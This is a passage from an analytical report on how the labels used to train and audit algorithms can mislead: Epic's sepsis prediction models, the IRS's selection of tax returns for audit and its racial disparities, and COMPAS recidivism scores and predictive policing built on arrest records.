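| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The good results in the top row include scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The bottom row covers only scores from before doctors had acted. There, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as among all patients, so an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

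All three rows come from the same model at the same hospital. An earlier cut-off excludes scores that could reflect what doctors had already done. If the model had relied mainly on early physical signs of sepsis, it should still have distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it to some extent before the first order.

The results for each type of order also suggest that the model depended on doctors' suspicions. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores from before an order for fluids, close to the 0.62 in the middle row, but only 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a model that depended on their suspicions would perform worst before that order. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said she suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University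 of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024).

#### Whether scarce data could explain the drop

The model may do worse early in a hospital stay simply because the records contain less information then, which would hurt any model's performance. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria.

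Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

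The comparison model lost 0.09 without any orders to rely on, so more than half of Epic's 0.15 drop may have come from predicting earlier. The remaining 0.06 is better evidence of leakage. The method may also have lowered both figures because it uses each patient's highest score. A sepsis patient whose doctor acts within an hour has only a few scores, while a patient who never needs treatment may have hundreds.

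Whatever the mix of causes, version 1 did not usefully rank Michigan's patients before doctors acted. It may have performed better elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But the timing problem also occurred outside Michigan. TechTarget describes a separate study in which clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the more accurate thresholds.

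An alert may still be useful when doctors already suspect sepsis. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports faster treatment and fewer days in hospital after alerts from Epic's model. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, covers what appears to be the same randomised trial, with 598 emergency patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. But the alerts also went to a pharmacist, who may have sped up treatment regardless of the model's accuracy.

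### Version 2 and its new label

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

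Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function at around the same time. Version 2 learns to predict this with a more flexible technique that combines many decision trees. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' records, whereas version 1 used the same formula everywhere.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally trained copies of the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It repeated the cut-off test, using the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that doctors had recognised sepsis.

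| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC before doctors acted | Median warning before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the sepsis cases that the model caught. Even so, the severe drop seen in version 1 has almost disappeared. The researchers also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site, both before onset and before doctors acted. This comparison is fairer than one with the older Michigan figures, which were based on a different definition of sepsis.

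The figures leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model could not give those patients a reliable score. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available.

#### False alarms

Version 2 still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

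The usual way of evaluating these models may also make them look better than they are. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

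One reason is that the usual method ignores false alerts given to sepsis patients long before they fall ill. Another is that patients without sepsis often go home within hours, so they have less time to trigger a false alert. Local training would probably raise the Tufts figures. Locally trained copies had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores, though the evaluations used different methods.

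### Three definitions of sepsis

The Sepsis-3 label used in version 2 still depends on doctors' actions. The standard way to identify a suspected infection in hospital records is to look for a culture and antibiotics, both of which a doctor has to order. The label therefore misses sepsis in patients who never received them, however ill they were.

This also complicates auditing a live system. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward classifying the patient as a sepsis case. The model could then appear accurate partly because doctors acted on its alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched to version 2.

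Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding version 2's scores from clinicians. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained this version on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. The software then scored patients in 198,494 later encounters, and the researchers compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis.

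| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; label for version 2 | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction, whichever came first | 3,881 | 0.85 |

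Sepsis-3 yielded about two and a half times as many cases as SEP-1 among the same patients. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore report quite different numbers of cases, missed cases and false alarms. For version 1, Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, far above the 0.63 at Michigan. The definition may explain only part of that gap, because the hospitals also differed.

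Version 2 did well on all three definitions, including the two that Epic had not trained it to predict. This would be hard to explain if the model had only learned the quirks of Sepsis-3.

Dutta and colleagues excluded scores recorded after an order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics and found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3. But their version of Sepsis-3 already used a culture or antibiotics to set the time of onset, so the exclusion removed very few scores. The AUROC for SEP-1 fell only slightly, and this result is more persuasive because SEP-1 dates onset from signs of illness in the patient.

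Excluding scores from after the first lactate order had a larger effect, reducing the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could be due to leakage, or the exclusion may have left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart. The second explanation fits the rise in another measure of accuracy from 0.24 to 0.38, since that measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common. The reduced AUROC of 0.75 is still well above version 1's 0.47.

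### When doctors would have treated

A perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 onset might still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

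At Mass General Brigham, version 2 crossed a balanced alert threshold a median of 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. If clinicians there wanted to start treatment seven hours before onset, as in the survey, a typical alert would arrive more than three hours after that point. The two figures come from different patients, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward. Still, a hospital that wants its alerts to prompt treatment could train a model on when experienced clinicians think treatment should begin. Collecting those labels would be slow because clinicians would have to review each case.

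### Effects on patients

None of these accuracy tests measured whether alerts saved lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared patients in one health system before and after clinicians began seeing the scores from Epic's model. The study covered 101,138 encounters, 14,254 of them from the four months after the change. The researchers used the earlier records to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

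In the later period, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.52% rather than 47.04%. This is encouraging because false alarms could have led doctors to prescribe more.

The fall in deaths looks too large for the alerts alone to explain. It equals a third of all expected hospital deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths nationally. The alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis, or save many patients with other illnesses. There was no comparison group of hospitals without the alerts, and the later period ran from late August to late December, so it missed the second half of winter. Changes in the patients or in other parts of their care may account for some of the improvement. A randomised trial of version 2 could separate the effect of the alerts from these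 changes.

### What customers could see and what Epic held

Michigan's researchers could move the cut-off because their hospital had stored both the scores and the times of doctors' orders. The University of Michigan said they "only had to pull the data". An auditor can run the cut-off test on any warning system without knowing how the developer defined sepsis, if the records show when each score appeared and when staff first acted.

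Explaining the result was harder, because Epic held the definition of the label. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training on a private website. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that when the first Michigan study appeared, there was little public information about the model's performance and no published independent validation.

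Access to patient records was not enough to lead customers to check the model. By 2021, Epic had 170 customers for it, representing hundreds of hospitals, and many of these customers presumably had the same kinds of records as Michigan. An audit also requires data scientists, whom smaller hospitals may not have. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, no rule required hospitals to report centrally when a patient received poor care because of faulty AI.

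These checks matter more with local training, because each hospital that uses it has a slightly different model. In the four-system study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham lets a hospital find its own threshold before the alerts affect care.

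In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

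## Tax audits and the value of random checks

A tax agency learns whether a return was wrong only if it audits that return, whereas a hospital usually learns what happened to its patients whether or not its software flagged them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 individual returns for 2014, and it chose nearly all of those audits because it suspected a problem.

The IRS also audits a small number of returns at random. Researchers used the results to study why it audited Black taxpayers roughly three to five times as often as other taxpayers. Much of the gap came from the kind of error the IRS chose to look for among low-income workers. In simulations, looking for all unpaid tax instead reversed the gap among these workers and found more money.

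### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS selects returns to audit with statistical models, fixed rules and, less often, tips. It keeps the details secret so that taxpayers can't learn to avoid audits. About half of its audits for 2014 were of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, although only 19% of taxpayers claimed it. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. Its size depends on the claimant's income and number of children, who must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year.

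A program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It compares each return with other records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions, and picks returns using rules and risk scores, with no human review. According to government documents, its purpose is to find people who do not qualify for the refundable credits they claim. Some claimants also hide business income, but the program's objective covers only overclaimed credits.

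### Why random audits are needed

Ordinary audits produce selective labels because the IRS records errors only on the returns it picks. If it mostly checks claims about children, its records will contain many wrong claims about children and little about hidden business income. A model trained on those records would keep flagging the same kinds of returns.

The recorded results of audits can also be misleading. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, asking for documents on a few points, and it generally disallows the claim if the claimant does not reply. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which up to 75% of EITC mail audits ended in a finding of error because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter did not arrive or the documents were insufficient. Some of those taxpayers may have been entitled to the credit.

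The random audits, which the IRS calls the National Research Program, avoid both problems. Each year examiners check about 15,000 returns almost line by line. The IRS samples some kinds of taxpayers more heavily than others, so researchers weight the results to represent the whole population. The audits show how much tax people underreport on returns that no algorithm would have picked. To test a selection rule that the IRS has never used, researchers can also apply it to the random sample and add up the known errors on the returns it selects.

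Random audits make up only about 2% of audits, but each takes much more of an examiner's time than other audits, and they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. They also miss some tax evasion by people with very high incomes. This matters less for EITC claimants.

### Getting access to tax data

No one outside the government holds the country's tax returns, so a study like the hospital one required the government's cooperation. University researchers worked with staff from the IRS and the Treasury on *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They had anonymised data on 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

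The IRS told members of the team how it selected returns but did not let them publish details that would help people avoid audits. The Treasury also reviewed the results before publication to protect confidential information. These limits left the main findings intact, but other researchers cannot check the secret parts of the selection process.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used mortgage applications to find how common each first name was in each racial group, and census data for surnames and neighbourhoods. The method multiplies the probabilities from these sources, assuming that names and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. That assumption is probably false, so the researchers checked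 their estimates against self-reported race in North Carolina voter records for about 2.5 million matched taxpayers, and found them reasonably accurate.

A probability still doesn't show which individuals are Black, and two ways of calculating the audit gap can give different answers. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. The IRS audits 26 people in the first group and 14 in the second.

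- If Black and non-Black people within each group face the same audit rate, the overall rates are 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others, a gap of 0.72 percentage points.
- If the audit rate depends only on race, or on something tied to race such as family structure, the rates must be 3% and 1%, a gap of 2 points.

The first calculation weights each taxpayer's audit result by the estimated probability that they are Black. The second is the slope from a regression of audits on that probability. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two results if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability and if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants.

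Other studies of tax data face the same difficulty. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces another method and applies it to the tax deduction for mortgage interest, which may mostly benefit racial groups with high rates of home ownership.

### The gap in audit rates

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. In North Carolina, where data on self-reported race were available, the gap was 0.84 points, or 1.28 when the sample was weighted to resemble the whole country. Similar gaps appeared in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

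Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but this explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The difference was largest, at more than four percentage points, among unmarried men who claimed dependents. Computers select most EITC returns for audit without using race, so officials probably didn't cause the gap by treating identical returns differently.

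Black claimants might still have faced more audits because they underreported more tax. To test this, the researchers needed the audit rate for people of the same race who had underreported the same amount. For racial group j and amount k, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(audit | j, k) = Pr(k | audit, j) × Pr(audit | j) / Pr(k | j).

Ordinary audits provide the first term on the right, and the estimated audit rates provide the second. The denominator is the share of everyone in group j who underreported by k, including people the IRS did not audit, so it has to come from random audits.

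Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited them more often than other claimants. The selection process therefore did not meet IRS officials' own standard. They have said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA).

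### Looking for all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate choosing audits under different objectives. They trained one model to predict the dollar amount of wrongly claimed refundable credits and another to predict all underreported tax. Each model ranked the returns, and the researchers selected the top 1.45%, the share of EITC returns that the IRS audited. They also ranked the returns by the true amounts, which an agency can't know in advance, to separate the effect of the objective from that of prediction errors.

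| Returns ranked by | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Underreported tax found per year | Examination cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

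Predicting total underreporting instead of credits reversed the racial gap and uncovered 79% more underreported tax. The dollar figures are the adjustments that examiners recommended, so the government would collect less after appeals and unpaid bills.

The two objectives select returns with different kinds of error. When the researchers ranked returns by true credit overclaims, 80% of the selected returns wrongly claimed a dependent. When they ranked by true total underreporting, 86% understated business income. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, while unreported income has no such limit.

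An estimated 27% of Black claimants made errors about dependents, compared with 16% of other claimants. Lower marriage rates may be one reason, because someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

The IRS audited 2.99% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, close to the rates from the model that predicted credit overclaims. This similarity supports the researchers' conclusion that the choice of objective contributed to the gap, although they could not publish a test of the agency's own model.

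Prediction errors probably widened the gap. If the IRS had had perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.95. One likely source of error was the birth records used to check whether a child was related to the claimant. The father's identity was missing for 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of children on other claimants' returns. The IRS could therefore reduce the gap somewhat with better data, even if it kept looking only for credit overclaims.

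### The chance of an error or the amount owed

An agency also has to choose whether to look for the returns most likely to contain an error or those with the largest errors. Black and colleagues compared the two approaches using random audits of taxpayers at all income levels. They trained some models to predict the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200, and others to predict the amount. Each simulation selected 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014.

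| Prediction and method | Underreported tax found per year | Audits with no significant error | Examination cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, simple linear model | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
| Chance of error, many decision trees | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Amount owed, many decision trees | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |

The simple linear model resembles the method the IRS has historically used. A more flexible model predicted errors more accurately but halved the tax found. It selected mainly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, whose errors were easier to predict, and nobody in the highest-earning fifth. Predicting the amount of the error instead moved audits towards people with high incomes, who owed the most. This more than tripled the tax found, although more audits turned up nothing significant.

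Black and colleagues also tried to fix the distribution by adding standard fairness constraints to the flexible error model. The constraints worked poorly, and one cut the tax found to about $0.5 billion. Changing what the model predicted was far more effective.

Selecting returns by the predicted chance of an error, rather than the predicted amount, did not have a consistent effect on the racial gap in audits. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, it raised the Black audit rate relative to that of other taxpayers when the target was any underreported tax, but lowered it when the target was only overclaimed credits. In 2023 Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told CNN that a focus on "lower dollar, higher certainty claims" was a factor in the gap, as KTVZ reported. The later simulations suggest that the kind of error mattered more than the preference for certainty.

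### The agency's case for cheap audits

Cost is the best argument for the IRS's approach. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency an average of $370 in examiners' time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Audits of business income also need more experienced examiners, whom the IRS can't hire and train quickly.

With a fixed budget, the cheaper audits may find more money. The $13 million spent on the credit model's selections would pay for only about a tenth of the audits chosen by the total-underreporting model. At that model's average of about $10,000 per return, those audits would find roughly $400 million, compared with the credit model's $2.3 billion, though the returns at the top of the list might yield more than average. Black and colleagues found a similar reversal when they limited examination costs to $125 million. Choosing returns by the chance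 of error found $3.7 billion, compared with $2.2 billion when choosing them by predicted amount.

Congress could change that calculation by giving the IRS more money. In the simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, switching the audit target to total underreporting costs an extra $121 million and finds an extra $1.8 billion. Even if every audit took as long as a random one, the extra cost would be $295 million. An agency with a tight budget might therefore prefer credit audits because they cost less, but their lower cost does not show that they are the best use of public money.

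Mail audits are also cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an error. This saves examiners' time but shifts the burden to people who did not understand the letter or could not find the documents. Most EITC audits also take place before the IRS pays the refund, so a low-income family may wait months for money it is owed. The agency's cost figures do not include these burdens on taxpayers.

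The IRS also faces political pressure to stop wrong EITC payments, which account for about a quarter of spending on the credit. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in return for Republican support for the credit's funding. But Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors. The change also would not mean more audits of honest EITC claimants, since about 90% of the returns that the total-underreporting model selected had underreported tax, compared with 89% for the credit model.

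### What the IRS changed

The team released the first version of the study in January 2023. In May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned". In September the IRS (2023) said that its own research had confirmed the general findings and that it had begun to change how it selected EITC returns for audit.

In one change, the IRS began adjusting its selection of returns during the tax season to find the most productive cases. It had been taking a fixed number of cases from some groups of returns even as those groups changed. An advisory subcommittee explained in a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024) that people who claim the EITC late in the season differ from those who file early.

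The largest change was in the number of audits. TIGTA found that the division handling most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. This reduces the number of Black taxpayers who face audits, but it would not by itself change the ratio between Black and non-Black audit rates among claimants. The IRS had another reason to make the cut, a 2022 Treasury order not to use new funding to increase audit rates for households earning under $400,000.

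In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database and planned two trials of machine-learning models. The first model would look for all kinds of errors in EITC claims. The second would look for wrongly claimed business expenses, and its trial would use audits by mail to test whether the IRS can pursue business errors more cheaply. The agency also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents, but the records still lacked many fathers, especially Black and Hispanic fathers.

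As of May 2025, the IRS had no results showing whether these changes had narrowed the racial gap and had set no target for reducing it. It planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers after most of the new audits had closed. TIGTA recommended that the IRS define how it would measure success, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the Dependent Database's rules and filters, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. In January 2025 the IRS told GAO that it expected to finish guidance on using fairness research in its audit plans by January 2026. The TIGTA and GAO reports do not show whether the IRS met that date or whether the new models remained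 in use after their trials.

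## Arrest records used as a measure of crime

Many American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers train and test these tools on arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on who breaks the law. Nobody can check a random sample of people for crimes the way the IRS can audit a random sample of tax returns.

In 2016 reporters compared one such score with what happened to thousands of defendants in the two years after they were scored. Their findings set off a long dispute about how to measure fairness. But their outcome data also came from arrests, so neither side could use them to test whether arrest was the right thing to predict.

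### Matching scores to court records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that Northpointe, now Equivant, sells to courts and other agencies. One of them rates a person's risk of recidivism, meaning a new offence, on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

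Florida's strong open-records laws allowed the news organisation ProPublica to check the scores without Northpointe's help. The county sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up each person's name and date of birth in the county's online criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

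The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies gave both more attention than low scores. The table shows the results for Black and White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
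| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate (share rated higher risk among those with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share rated low risk among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share with a new arrest among those rated higher risk) | 63% | 59% |

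Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk COMPAS score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

### Why both sides' figures were right

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its main defence was that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Other critics tested COMPAS across the whole range of scores and found that it was calibrated.

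The company also objected to the grouping of medium and high scores. ProPublica counted only high scores in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* and found a wider gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be rated high risk. This answered the objection about grouping but not the company's main defence.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures were compatible. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. Then

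FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the predictions are perfect.

Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk are arrested again, so the tool is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
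|---|---|---|
| High score (with a new arrest) | 50 (30) | 25 (15) |
| Low score (with a new arrest) | 50 (10) | 75 (15) |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40, or 25% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

The base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that, to equalise both the predictive values and the false positive rates, COMPAS would have to give low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%.

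The choice between these measures depends on what a court does with the score. If a higher score brings a harsher penalty, the gap in false positives means that Black defendants who are not rearrested receive that penalty more often. But a judge also has good reason to want a score of 7 to indicate the same risk for every defendant.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data that both sides had missed. The reporters had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. This left in 998 people with new arrests who should also have been removed, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Without them, the predictive values fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates are calculated only from people with no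 new arrest and so don't change.

### Offences that never led to an arrest

In the notation of the calibration test, Y is a new arrest and H is a new crime. Every figure in the dispute compared the score with Y. ProPublica's main story called new charges over two years "the same benchmark used by the creators of the algorithm". The audit was therefore a fair test of Northpointe's accuracy claims, but the reporters checked the model against the developer's own label.

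Chouldechova acknowledged that the data did not record reoffending, which was the outcome of interest. According to FBI figures in the same paper, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest had probably committed new crimes.

In the example above, suppose the police caught everyone in group A who reoffended but missed ten reoffenders in group B, all with low scores. Each group now contains 40 reoffenders. A low score means a 20% chance of reoffending in group A and a 33% chance in group B, so the tool is not calibrated. The false negative rate in group B is 63% rather than 50%. An auditor with only arrest records would still see the original table.

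Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many reoffenders police would have to miss to overturn the findings on COMPAS. They assumed that police had missed more reoffenders among White defendants than among Black ones. Among more than 2,000 White defendants, 20 extra missed reoffenders could make COMPAS fail a standard calibration test if all 20 had a score of 8. If police missed no more than a tenth of White reoffenders at any score, 30 were enough.

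These are worst cases, so they don't prove that COMPAS was miscalibrated, but they do show that the evidence for its calibration was fragile. The researchers also tried assuming that White defendants had really reoffended as often as the arrest records suggested Black defendants had. For most ways of distributing the hidden cases, the gaps in error rates grew even though the base rates were now equal.

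Hidden offences could also make a tool look less fair than it is. A score that the same researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk for White offenders. That apparent error could disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

Researchers have nevertheless used the Broward data as a standard test for new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports results on it only as a technical comparison and warns that no reliable record of the truth exists. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cautions that fairness measured on biased data may differ greatly from an algorithm's true fairness.

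### Arrest rates by crime and place

Developers have tried to avoid the problem by checking scores against arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these arrests were a better measure. The study used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The records describe the offender whether or not police made an arrest.

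| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, mostly because arrest rates were lower in places with more Black offenders. In Memphis, for example, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

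A score trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, since few rapes lead to an arrest. A defendant's criminal history, which many tools use as an input, has the same gaps.

Even these records are incomplete. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and some police agencies may leave out incidents that did not end in an arrest. The differences between places could partly reflect how agencies keep records.

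For drug crimes, the bias runs the other way. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased because social biases distort the link between offending and arrest. That distortion is real, but its direction depends on the crime and the place, so an auditor cannot remove it with a single correction for race.

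Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their work on label bias to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county to find out whether a risk score should use the location of the arrest. They had data on new arrests but none on new crimes, so they simulated the crimes under different assumptions about how neighbourhood affects behaviour.

### Drug arrests compared with a survey

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and William Isaac used a measure of drug crime in Oakland, California, that did not come from the police. They combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks a representative sample of Americans about their drug use. This gave an estimate of the number of drug users in each square of a grid covering the city.

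The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly, with more users wherever more people lived. But in the police records, two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the Oakland records through an algorithm that PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, had published in a journal. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of recently recorded crimes to predict the next day's crime rate in each square. Police would then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest predicted rates. In the simulation of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

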